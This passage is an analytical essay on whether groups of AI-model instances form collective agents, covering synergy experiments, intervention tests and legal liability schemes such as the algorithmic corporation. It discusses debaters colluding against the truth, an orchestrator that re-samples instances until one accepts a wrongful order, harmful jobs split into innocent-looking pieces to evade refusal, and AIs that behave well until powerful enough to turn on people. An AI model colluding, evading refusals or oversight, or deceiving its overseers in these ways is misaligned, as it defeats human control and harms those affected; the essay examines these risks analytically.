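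The fact that instances never respond to one another is not enough to satisfy Condition 2. Suppose ten isolated buyers must each order a tenth of the gloves the wards need, and the operator tells all ten whenever the need changes. If the need doubles, each buyer's order doubles, and so does the total, just as it would with a single buyer. The buyers' policies respond to the world, so Proposition 16 does not apply, and the one-agent model correctly predicts the effect of this intervention. The model would fail if the operator changed only one buyer's instructions, since the other nine would carry on as before.

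An appendix to the paper offers only suggestions about language-model agents. One concerns debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides. The method relies on the debaters being adversaries. If they colluded, they could form a collective agent with some goal other than the truth, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could help rule this out. Two debaters with frozen weights and fixed instructions meet condition 2 during a debate, even though they answer each other's arguments, because an argument is information and their policies for handling it do not change. Training them against each other, however, changes each policy in response to the other. The assurance would therefore be limited, because a pair that had learned to collude in training could keep colluding with fixed policies, and the proposition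 would not detect it.

### Synergy in groups of copies

The causal approach needs a model of what the group wants. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, instead tried to tell integrated groups from loose ones using only records of their behaviour. He measured synergy, the information that several members give together but none gives alone.

Toss two fair coins and let Y be whether they match. Either coin alone tells us nothing about Y, but both together settle it, so the whole bit of information is synergistic. Two thermometers in one room, by contrast, give mostly the same information about the temperature, which is redundant. The total information that two sources X₁ and X₂ give about Y divides into four parts:

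I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

If X₁ and X₂ are always identical, all the information they provide is redundant. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, conclude that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts cannot produce synergy, which requires parts that differ in function or context. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they need some other difference, such as different roles or evidence, to complement one another.

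In Riedl's experiments, groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number from 0 to 50, trying to make the ten guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents did not see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. A group usually fails if all its agents use the same strategy. If the target is 137 and all ten agents search by halving the range, they guess 25, 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14, for totals of 250, 120, 180, 150, 130 and 140. If they keep guessing alike, they can then only alternate between 130 and 140, so some agents have to guess higher than others to reach 137.

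Riedl gave 200 groups each of three prompts:

- **Plain:** the rules and advice to search by halving the range.
- **Persona:** the same, plus an invented character for each agent, with a name, a job and a personality.
- **Theory of mind:** the same as the persona prompt, plus an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

One of his measures was how much two agents' current guesses together predict their next guesses beyond what either predicts alone. About 32% of the groups showed significant synergy by this measure: 37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt. Another measure compared how well the group's error predicts its own next value with the sum of how well each agent predicts it. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed this test at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, so the evidence from this test comes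 from statistics pooled over many groups.

Riedl's third measure, Total Stability, is how well sets of three agents predict the group's next error. It was indistinguishable from zero with the plain and persona prompts and clearly positive with the theory-of-mind prompt. Riedl concludes that the theory-of-mind prompt turned the system "from a collection of individuals into a collective group". Groups given this prompt had both stable roles and alignment on the target, while differences within the plain-prompt groups came mostly from random variation.

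Some of the evidence for synergy depends on how the data are analysed. One check sorted the guesses into three categories and compared the groups with simulated agents that only halve the range. Only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy (p = 0.025). When Riedl instead removed only linear trends from the same three-category data, the theory-of-mind groups were the only ones that did not show synergy (p = 0.991). Integration also did not bring more success overall, as the three prompts had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), which fits the idea that a group needs both different contributions and a common aim.

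Results for other models varied. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solved the task in 5.5% to 14% of games, compared with 51% to 75% for the three larger models. Genewein and colleagues left open how much synergy copies of one model could achieve. Riedl's results suggest that they can achieve some, though the experiments used a single task and mostly models from 2024 and 2025.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of 2 to 17 language-model agents with human groups playing the same game. When players learned the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77% of it in the next round. The models' groups corrected about 139%, so they tended to swing back and forth past the target. In large human groups, 19% of players kept one number for an entire game, which left fewer people to coordinate,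 but no model did this. The models tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and training could make a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, switch numbers less often.

Synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. Two coins have synergy with respect to whether they match, but they have no goals. An office whose reviewers always agreed would have hardly any synergy, but a model that treated the office as one agent could still predict its orders well. Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition. The measure is more useful for finding out whether instances complement one another than for deciding whether they form an agent.

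### An intervention test for instances

An investigator can use ideas from the causal account to test the supply office for collective agency. She first writes down the one-agent model, including its goal, and the translation ω. In this model, the office wants the lowest expected cost and should leave the manufacturer when the delivery rate falls below 91%. She then changes one member's information or goal and compares the office's behaviour with the prediction.

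**Changing one member's information.** Suppose three reviewers each see the records of 20 different deliveries, 19 of which arrived. The investigator changes one reviewer's records to show only 15 arrivals. An agent that knew all the evidence would put the delivery rate at 53 out of 60, or 88%, and switch. If the reviewers vote, the office does not switch, because two of them still see a rate of 95%.

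The office has then failed as an agent that knows everything its members know, but it may still pass as an agent whose evidence consists of whatever two of its reviewers accept. Both models are reasonable, but the investigator must choose between them before she sees the result. Jørgensen and colleagues leave most restrictions on ω to the modeller, so an investigator who chose ω afterwards could fit almost any result.

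**Changing one member's goal.** Suppose ten buyers each order ten boxes a week to meet a need of 100, and the investigator tells one of them to order nothing. If the buyers work separately, the total falls to 90. A single agent that wanted 100 boxes would still order 100. Let d be the fall in the changed buyer's order and D the fall in the total. The degree of compensation is

C = 1 − D/d

If the other nine raise their orders so that the total falls only to 97, C is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Buyers who act separately score 0, and buyers who make up the whole shortfall score 1.

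Compensation does not distinguish a group agent from instances that merely cooperate, because each buyer may want the wards stocked and notice the shortage. To help tell the two apart, the investigator makes a third change, giving every buyer evidence against an entry in the register.

| Change | Separate instances | Cooperating instances | Group agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer stops ordering | The total falls by that buyer's share | The others make up the shortfall if they notice it | The office finds a way to make up the shortfall |
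| One reviewer sees worse records | Only that reviewer's opinion changes | The others change theirs if it persuades them | The register changes if the office's rule requires it, and the orders follow |
| All buyers see evidence against a register entry | Each buyer follows its own evidence | The buyers agree on a new plan | The orders follow the register until the office revises the entry |

The last row matters most because it is the only one where the office's judgment differs from what its current buyers would conclude. If their orders still follow the register, we can predict those orders better by ascribing the judgment to the office than by using each buyer's own reading of the evidence.

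#### Removing the channel

Shared weights can make instances react alike without any coordination, so the investigator also needs a control in which the instances cannot reach one another. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with such a control. In each run, four agents got a short arithmetic task and a place to save notes. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to multiply the digit sum of 861298 by a number it did not have, the digit sum of 659838. Its partner had 659838 but not 861298. No prompt mentioned other agents, and the instructions described the notes as part of the agent's own workspace, although all four agents shared them.

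Both agents saved their own results, 34 and 39, looked at the notes again, found the missing number and submitted 1,326. In two independently built versions of the experiment, both partners succeeded in 49 and 47 of 50 runs. When the researchers made the notes private and left everything else the same, no pair succeeded in either version. When they removed an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, agents running on GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in 1 of 50 runs, down from 50 of 50.

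Counting messages or shared files would have been a poorer test. In the same run, two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their answers under the same name. One opened the other's answer, decided it was wrong and submitted its own. A count of reads would include this as contact between agents, but it changed nothing. In the supply office, the investigator could likewise make the register private to each buyer and repeat the changes. If C stays at 0.7, the buyers are responding to something else, such as the stock level on the wards.

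#### Repeating the test

A single successful prediction may be luck, especially when instances sample their answers at random. The investigator should run each change many times, hold out some changes for testing the model, and compare its errors with those of a baseline that predicts no change, as in the voting simulation.

She should also vary details that ought not to matter. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) did this with a single agent that had to reach a goal on a grid, altering the grid in ways that kept the task equally difficult and checking whether the agent's behaviour changed. For the office, she could swap the two manufacturers' names and records. If the office switches only when the unreliable manufacturer comes first in the file, it is not tracking reliability.

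### Goals that fit anything

A well-known difficulty in inferring goals from behaviour is that some utility function can rationalise almost any behaviour. The goal being tested must therefore rule something out, unlike "the office does what it prefers". If the goal is to minimise expected cost, for example, the office should not stay with a manufacturer once it has evidence of an 88% delivery rate. Even when the office's behaviour fits a definite goal, that result covers only the interventions that someone tried. The models also describe equilibria, in which the policies have settled, so they suit an office with stable procedures better than one whose instances keep rewriting them.

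The behavioural definition is also much broader than List and Pettit's. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that it might apply to a school of fish avoiding a predator or to a market of buyers and sellers, neither of which has an authorised voice. The pairs with the shared notes nearly meet the definition too. The numbers differed from run to run, and the pairs' answers nearly always followed both numbers, as a single agent's would if it knew both. But no prompt had told either partner that the other existed, so the pair hardly had a shared intention, let alone a procedure for forming judgments together.

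Besides successful predictions, a realist such as List would want to find the state that encodes the office's belief. The investigator can test whether the register entry is that state by editing it while leaving every instance's instructions and evidence unchanged. If the orders then change as they would if the office had changed its mind, the entry functions as a belief.

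## Who is responsible for what a collection of instances does

Suppose the hospital supply office orders gloves because of an entry in its register, the gloves tear, and several patients get infections. The instances that wrote the entry shut down weeks ago. The operator gave the office sensible instructions, and the developer sold a model that had passed its tests. The entry explains the order the way a belief explains a person's action, but the patients will want to know who is to blame and who will compensate them.

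### Responsibility gaps

Responsibility is also hard to assign in companies. In 1987 the passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel after leaving port with its bow doors open, and almost two hundred people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and nothing on the bridge showed the captain that they were open. An inquiry found sloppiness and terrible safety procedures throughout the ferry company. Yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. List, who takes the example from Pettit, blames the law for focusing on individuals and not treating the company itself as something that could be responsible, when the whole organisation had failed.

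List adapts a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A responsibility gap occurs when three things are true:

- A "merely minimal agent" does something. Such an entity can act but does not count as a bearer of responsibility.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for what it did.
- A normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it.

A purchasing clerk who ignored a recall notice would be responsible for the infections. If the office ignored the notice, and neither the operator nor the developer could reasonably have prevented this, there is a responsibility gap. Whether such a gap exists depends largely on what counts as reasonable prevention. List thinks manufacturers and operators are not excused merely because they could not predict what their system would do.

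List objects to accepting such responsibility gaps as merely regrettable, as we do when a storm causes harm, because a corporate harm comes from an agent's intentional actions. But he also denies that wanting to fill a gap is a reason to blame whatever caused the damage. A hurricane isn't responsible for its destruction, even if we can trace little of it to people. We have to show that an entity is fit to be held responsible before we blame it.

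### Three conditions of fitness

List gives three conditions, adapted from his work with Pettit, and assumes that together they are necessary and sufficient:

- **Moral agency:** the entity can make normative judgments about its choices, such as that one of them is wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to assess its choices normatively, or at least reasonable access to that information.
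- **Control:** it has the control required to choose between its options.

In a collection of instances, different parts can easily meet different conditions. One instance reviews orders for ethical problems, another has read the recall notice, and a third can cancel the order. It is tempting to conclude that the office meets all three. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, describes this mistake in debates about machine consciousness and calls it the mereological quantifier shift. Write Fᵢ(x) for "x meets condition i". The inference runs

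from ∀i ∃x Fᵢ(x) to ∃x ∀i Fᵢ(x)

that is, from "for every condition, something meets it" to "something meets every condition". It is invalid, and a single name on the screen hides the error. For the office to be fit, its parts have to be connected. The instance that judges must be able to use the information, and its judgment must be able to stop the order.

#### Where the normative judgment is made

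Well-organised companies have compliance departments and ethics committees, which let them judge at the corporate level what is permissible and act on that judgment. Pettit calls such groups "conversable", because we can challenge what they do by giving them reasons. A collection of instances could similarly have reviewers whose rulings go into the register and bind the buyers.

Without one, the good judgment of the members does not carry over to the whole. Suppose that each instance refuses a certain wrongful order 90% of the time, and that an orchestrator which meets a refusal simply starts a fresh instance with the same request. If the instances respond independently, the chance that at least one of the first k complies is

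1 − 0.9ᵏ

Suppose an office of 20 instances receives a request to place an order, and the request passes from one instance to the next until one accepts. If each instance independently has a 10% chance of accepting, the office has about an 88% chance of placing the order, even though nearly every member would refuse. If one refusal stopped the order until someone reviewed it, the chance would fall to 10%. The normative judgment would then belong to the office in a useful sense, because the office could treat a member's refusal as a reason.

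#### Whether scattered information counts

Suppose one reviewer has read the recall notice and the buyer has not. One view is that the office knows whatever its members collectively know. A US appeals court approved a jury instruction along these lines in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report large cash withdrawals. Other courts have been more cautious, with good reason, because employees who never talk to each other may have no way to see what their separate facts imply together.

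List's phrase "reasonable access" gives a better test of whether the office has the information. If the notice is in the register and buyers consult the register before ordering, the office has it. If the reviewer wrote "no problems found" and shut down, the notice was only in its context, and no remaining instance can reach it. If the operator keeps a full log that the instances cannot open, only the operator had access.

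Because the instances share weights, all of them know that a hospital should not use recalled gloves. An office of instances that harms someone will therefore seldom be able to claim that it did not know the norm, but it will often have been unaware of something that one of its members had read.

List's condition is meant to excuse agents who lack information through no fault of their own. An office whose procedures throw away recall notices is hardly in that position, but the fault may belong to the person who designed the procedures. An orchestrator can also deliberately cause ignorance in its subagents by dividing a harmful job into pieces that each look innocent, so that only the orchestrator has the relevant knowledge.

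#### Who can stop the act

The buyer can decline to send the order, and the operator can switch the office off. The reviewers have no control once they have voted. The office as a whole has control only if a judgment against the order would normally reach the buyer in time to stop it. If the office sends an order every ten seconds and an ethics review runs once an hour, up to 360 orders go out before the review can stop any. One agent on the July 2026 message board gave its peers forty seconds to object, and a procedure like that offers mostly nominal control.

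The office can have control even though the operator can shut it down, just as a company can make choices even though a state can close it. But the operator's power to shut the office down matters for the operator's own responsibility.

### Instance, operator and developer

Holding a group responsible does not excuse its members. List argues that they share responsibility for its actions to the extent that they played one of three roles. Someone in an enacting role carries out the act, such as a manager who does so knowingly, willingly and without coercion. Directors, owners, shareholders and regulators have authorising roles, and founders and institutional designers have an organisational-design role. He describes parallel roles for the people around an AI system. The instances in a collection can hold these roles too.

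| Role | Instance | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacting | The buyer sends the order | Staff approve or forward orders | Rarely involved, unless it runs the office itself |
| Authorising | An orchestrator lets a subagent spend money | The hospital puts the office to work and gives it a budget | The company offers the model for this kind of use |
| Design | An orchestrator sets up a team and its rules | Someone writes the voting rule and the standing instructions | The company trains the weights |

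An orchestrator that starts subagents, gives them permissions and sends the order occupies all three roles. If it is not fit to be held responsible, nobody bears the responsibility that a human manager would have had in its place. Each task an operator hands to an orchestrator, including deciding how to organise the other instances, therefore tends to widen this gap in responsibility.

However, deciding to hand it over is also an act of authorisation. List compares a system's designers with parents, who help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison fits a developer whose model someone else has adapted and deployed. It fits the hospital poorly because, unlike the parents of adults, the hospital writes the system's instructions, sets its budget and benefits from all its work.

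If a fault in training makes a model misread recall notices, the fault will appear in every office that uses the model. No office can tell from its own records that the others have the same fault, but the developer may be able to, so the developer's duty to look for faults should grow with the number of instances.

### What people cause and what instances constitute

List admits one difference between companies and AI systems. A company's members constitute it, so its attitudes depend entirely on theirs, although results such as the impossibility theorem of 2002 show that its judgment on a question may differ from its members' judgments on that question. The people around an AI system do not constitute it and only cause its attitudes. List does not think that this weakens his case, because no theorem is needed to show that the system's attitudes are distinct from those of its designers.

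List has a single AI system in mind. A collection involves both causation and constitution, because people cause the instances and the instances constitute the collection. The impossibility results, which he finds do not apply between people and AI systems, therefore apply between the instances and their collection. List does not make this extension of his argument himself, so it needs testing.

Suppose the office may use a new supplier only if the supplier's gloves are safe, it uses no forced labour and its papers are genuine. Three reviewers each doubt a different condition, so all three think buying from this supplier would be wrong. They vote on the conditions separately and accept each by two to one, so the office places the order. The supplier turns out to use forced labour.

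Every reviewer reported its view honestly and would have refused the order, and the buyer correctly followed the register. The operator chose a reasonable rule, since voting on premises is often the more accurate method. If anyone decided to buy the gloves, it was the office. A person who had weighed the same evidence and bought them would have been responsible for the purchase, so the case appears to fit Himmelreich's definition.

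The instances' votes make up the office's judgments, whereas the hospital's purchasing manager can only cause those judgments to change. If she comes to distrust the supplier, the register and the orders stay the same until she tells the office or edits something. If two reviewers change their votes on the same condition, the entry changes at once. But if the manager has to sign every entry, her judgment also helps make up the office's, and the office is a mixed group of people and instances.

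The argument does not cover collections whose members make no judgments, such as subagents that only copy dates. It also does not cover collections where one orchestrator decides alone, because the collection's judgment is then the orchestrator's.

In the supply office, the human operator wrote the voting rule and so partly determined how the reviewers' votes become a verdict. She has the design role and the responsibility that goes with it, but this does not make her a member of the office, just as legislators who write company law don't become members of companies.

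The result only partly shows that a responsibility gap exists. It shows that the office can reach a judgment that no instance holds, but whether human responsibility falls short depends on what we can fairly expect of people. The operator has a complete log, and a few lines of code could flag every order that the office accepts and all its reviewers reject. Once such a check is easy to run and well known, an operator who leaves it out is negligent, and she is responsible for the forced-labour order. For this reason, gaps are likely to be narrower in collections of instances than in companies, as long as somebody keeps the logs and reads them.

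### Objections to blaming groups and machines

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) deny that either robots or collective agents can be morally responsible. They argue that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack autonomy, because engineers produced it. A similar objection would apply to a company whose founders fixed its aims.

The objection has some force against an office that an operator configured an hour ago. It is weaker against one that has spent years revising its own procedures in response to complaints, because more and more of that office's character comes from its own decisions. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that the instances revised the procedures using dispositions that a developer trained into them. But humans do not choose their initial dispositions either. Defenders of the objection therefore need to explain why engineering undermines autonomy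 when upbringing does not. The case for a difference is strongest where the engineer chose the values on purpose.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be responsible because they cannot commit themselves to anything. He thinks a commitment requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A thermometer with a wrong reading has malfunctioned, whereas a person who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard is mistaken. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer in this respect, and adds that drawing tokens at random is not authorship.

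One of Keshet's examples is close to a collection of instances. A model generates several explanations and settles on the most frequent. Keshet denies that the model has thereby understood them as competing reasons or endorsed one as its own conclusion. He is right about a bare count of votes, but the supply office does more with its verdicts than count them. He also objects that a model may say in one context that promises ought to be kept and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. An office that searches its register for conflicts and holds later instances to the result has something like that capacity, even if no single instance does.

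Keshet could still call the register a large thermometer. Company minutes are also only marks on paper, but the company's human members read and understand them. A referee of List's article raised this worry, suggesting that an organisation may respond to reasons only because its human members do. List answers that it matters only whether the organisation responds at the corporate level, not how. That answer is harder to defend for a collection of instances than for a company, because the collection may have no human members. If Keshet is right about instances, nothing in the office understands the reasons the office responds to.

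Keshet's case is weaker where he says that models fail even the modest requirement of responding to reasons, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. Describing the mechanism doesn't settle that question, since one could also describe a person's brain without mentioning reasons, and she might still respond to them. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says that developers use sampling only after training, but in the reinforcement learning that Arbel and colleagues describe, a model produces answers during training and receives rewards for correct ones. This doesn't show that a model has commitments, but it does mean that its training involves more than learning to predict human text.

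Khadangi offers a criterion for when there is a single thing to which consequences belong. He calls it causal liability, and he intends it as part of a theory of consciousness rather than of law. A process qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- Its later states descend from its earlier ones through an unbroken physical chain.
- It settles between alternatives itself, instead of having an outside controller do so.
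- What it settles changes the conditions under which it later decides.
- Nothing else can take over the consequences in its place.

An instance restarted from a saved transcript after its process has ended breaks the chain. The supply office might keep the chain intact if its instances overlap and the register is in continuous use. Its earlier decisions also change the evidence for its later ones. But if a collection's consequences are simply the sum of what happens to each instance, as with the million chats that recommended flying on a Tuesday, they belong to no further process, and by this criterion the collection is not a single bearer.

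The criterion is a useful warning against assuming that a collection is one thing, but it would be too strict as a condition for legal liability. A company that takes over another can inherit debts from decisions it had no part in. In Khadangi's own experiments, live and copied states of a model behaved identically under matched randomness. A requirement that only the original can satisfy therefore makes no difference to conduct, which is what legal penalties are supposed to change.

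### Who should pay

List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or a human or corporate representative takes on full responsibility. Where it is unrealistic to make a system fit, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. The food industry works under this kind of rule. He expects strict liability to encourage safer systems and lead operators to buy insurance.

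*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's article, argues that requiring AI systems to be moral agents is too onerous. A diagnostic system might make fewer errors than doctors without being a moral agent. Banning it would lead to more deaths, and regulators can instead monitor its performance and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. The comment also argues that strict liability is unfair, because a responsibility gap exists only when nobody is fully responsible, yet strict liability makes someone fully liable.

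This is a good objection to treating payment as blame, but a less persuasive one to payment itself, since strict liability doesn't have to imply that whoever pays did wrong. The hospital chose to use the office and gains from it, while the infected patients did neither. If the hospital pays, it also has a reason to limit how many instances can spend money and to keep better logs.

The comment proposes no-fault insurance, which would compensate patients without declaring anyone liable. But if every hospital paid the same premium, a careless one would save money at the others' expense. Premiums that rose with each hospital's record of harm would restore the incentive to be careful, and the scheme would then resemble strict liability with the costs spread over time.

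The comment also observes that a company's members constitute it, which makes some of them natural candidates for liability, and that AI systems have no such members. A collection of instances does have members, but holding them liable would do little for the patients, because the instances own nothing and most of them no longer exist.

#### The present legal position

People harmed by an AI agent cannot currently recover damages from it. Arbel and colleagues, describing American law as of January 2026, write that AI systems have no legal identity of their own. A customer injured by a shop assistant can sue the assistant, and often the employer too. If an AI agent causes the harm, the customer can sue only people and companies. Many legal scholars think the law should work this way. The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among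 human beings when machines cause injuries.

Few laws so far distinguish an AI system from its instances. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how to attribute an evasion when a system consists of millions of instances. A 2017 European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots that would make the robots responsible for repairing any damage they cause.

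A less radical option is to use negligence law, where courts judge conduct by an objective standard of reasonable care. A referee whom List quotes suggests that a deployer might be vicariously liable, as employers are for employees, whenever its AI agent acts unreasonably in pursuit of the deployer's purposes. This would not require showing that the AI was a moral agent. A court would also not have to decide which instance in a collection was careless, provided that all of them were working for the same deployer.

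### What a sanction could reach

Compensation can come from any solvent party, but deterrence has to affect whatever is choosing between courses of action. Suppose that an agent could gain g by breaking a rule. Let π be the chance that the authorities detect the breach and attribute it correctly, S the size of the fine, and W everything that the agent has to lose. An agent that cares only about its expected gains will comply if

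π × min(S, W) > g

Suppose an office would gain g = 8,000 euros by breaking a rule, and the fine S is 100,000 euros, imposed with probability π = 0.1. If the office has assets W of 200,000 euros, its expected loss from breaking the rule is 10,000 euros, so it complies. If it has only 20,000 euros, its expected loss is 2,000 euros, so it breaks the rule. For an instance that cares only about finishing its own task and will shut down in an hour, W is close to zero, and no fine will deter it, however large.

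A sanction could also target the model's weights. Retraining the model may prevent a repetition, but it repairs the model rather than deterring it, and it changes every other instance that uses those weights, including those in offices that did nothing wrong. If the instances do not care which of them succeeds, punishing one of them achieves as little as punishing one of the indifferent twins. Arbel and colleagues add that such twins could confess to each other's wrongdoing, or pass their assets to whichever of them escaped punishment. Instances could do the same with a few messages.

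The more promising targets are things that outlast the instances, such as the register, budget, permissions and the office's reputation with suppliers. They matter only if the instances' plans depend on them, and at present they usually belong to the operator.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, which would give a collection of AI systems something of its own to lose. Owners would normally risk only their stake, but courts could hold an owner liable for more if, for example, the owner had left the A-corp with too little money or used it to conceal a fraud.

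They intend it to solve two problems. The first, thin identity, is tying every AI action to a human principal. The second, thick identity, is sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did wrong. They argue that thin identity is not enough because the people responsible for an agent often cannot foresee or prevent what it does. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse for the law to punish only Walmart.

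#### Keys and permissions

The owner of a new A-corp gives an AI manager a secret cryptographic key, which works like an unforgeable signature. The manager can issue limited permissions to other instances. In the home-network story, one of the seventeen copies might be allowed to inspect settings without changing them, and another to spend up to 100 dollars. A public registry lets a bank or supplier check each signature and what it authorises, without needing to know whether today's instance is the same agent as yesterday's.

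Anything an instance does with a valid permission counts as the A-corp's act. The A-corp cannot argue in its defence that a subagent exceeded its instructions, since the law does not recognise the subagent. Investigators can trace each action through the chain of permissions to the manager's key, and then to the human owner. That would solve the thin problem for registered systems. It would not identify an AI that acted without credentials, so Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require A-corps for agents that deal with the public. They think voluntary adoption would fail, partly because some buyers prefer not to know who they are dealing with, and partly because accident victims never choose the agent that injures them.

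#### How coherent goals are supposed to emerge

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps, not officials, to determine which instances share a goal. Any agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and an A-corp's assets supply both. A manager that gives wide permissions to an instance with different goals risks having those assets misspent or lost in a lawsuit. It therefore has an incentive to share control only with instances whose goals it trusts.

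In one example, an instance with instructions to book a flight to Istanbul meets a copy with instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The first instance holds the key to an A-corp's resources. It might let the copy research taxis to the airport, then book one, and give it more permissions as trust grows. The copy may accept because it can do nothing without those resources. Managers will sometimes misjudge, but selection then favours better-organised A-corps, because those in which rival instances fight over the assets run out of money and computing power.

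The mechanism is plausible because ordinary firms work in much the same way, but it is still a prediction. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but responding to an incentive is much simpler than organising a corporation around one.

#### Objections

Arbel and colleagues answer the charge that they treat programs as people by saying that their scheme needs only behaviour that adjusts to costs, not fear or desire. They also consider an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to turn on people. They reply that an A-corp's wealth is visible and can be confiscated, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend a legal order they profit from. They answer the worry that A-corps would come to control the economy by arguing that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments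 can tax A-corps.

They mention two further objections that their replies do not cover, one about criminals who escape by switching identity and the other about catastrophic harms that happen only once. The second is serious because, in the inequality above, W can never exceed what the A-corp owns. An A-corp with a million euros risks the same amount whether it causes two million euros of damage or two billion. Selection does not help either, because it removes the culprits only after the harm. Minimum capital requirements or compulsory insurance would reduce the problem for moderate harms, as would a rule that makes owners pay the excess.

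The incentive works only if the AI managers expect to keep using what the A-corp earns. But Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a note that an owner whose aims differ from the managers' could withdraw all the money and close the A-corp. They suggest that an owner might find it profitable to let good managers spend some of the money on their own goals. Managers who doubted this would have less reason to protect the A-corp's assets.

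Selection also favours A-corps that pursue their goals efficiently, and these are not necessarily lawful. If detection is rare, a coherent A-corp can be better at profitable wrongdoing than a disorganised one. The scheme therefore depends on the state's ability to keep π high, which the signed records would help it do.

A coherent A-corp also need not be a group agent. Arbel and colleagues expect its goals generally to match those of its senior AI managers. If there is only one manager, the thickly identified agent may be that manager, with the corporation as its instrument. This could still work legally, because a fine would set back the goals that guided the act.

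Blaming an A-corp would require more, because nothing in its design obliges it to make normative judgments. If it avoids selling dangerous gloves only because lawsuits are expensive, it has treated patients' safety as a cost. List's proposal for powerful companies could add that obligation. Applied here, a regulator would license an A-corp for hospital purchasing only if it had a working procedure for deciding whether an order is permissible, if recall notices reached that procedure, and if its rulings could stop an order before it was sent.
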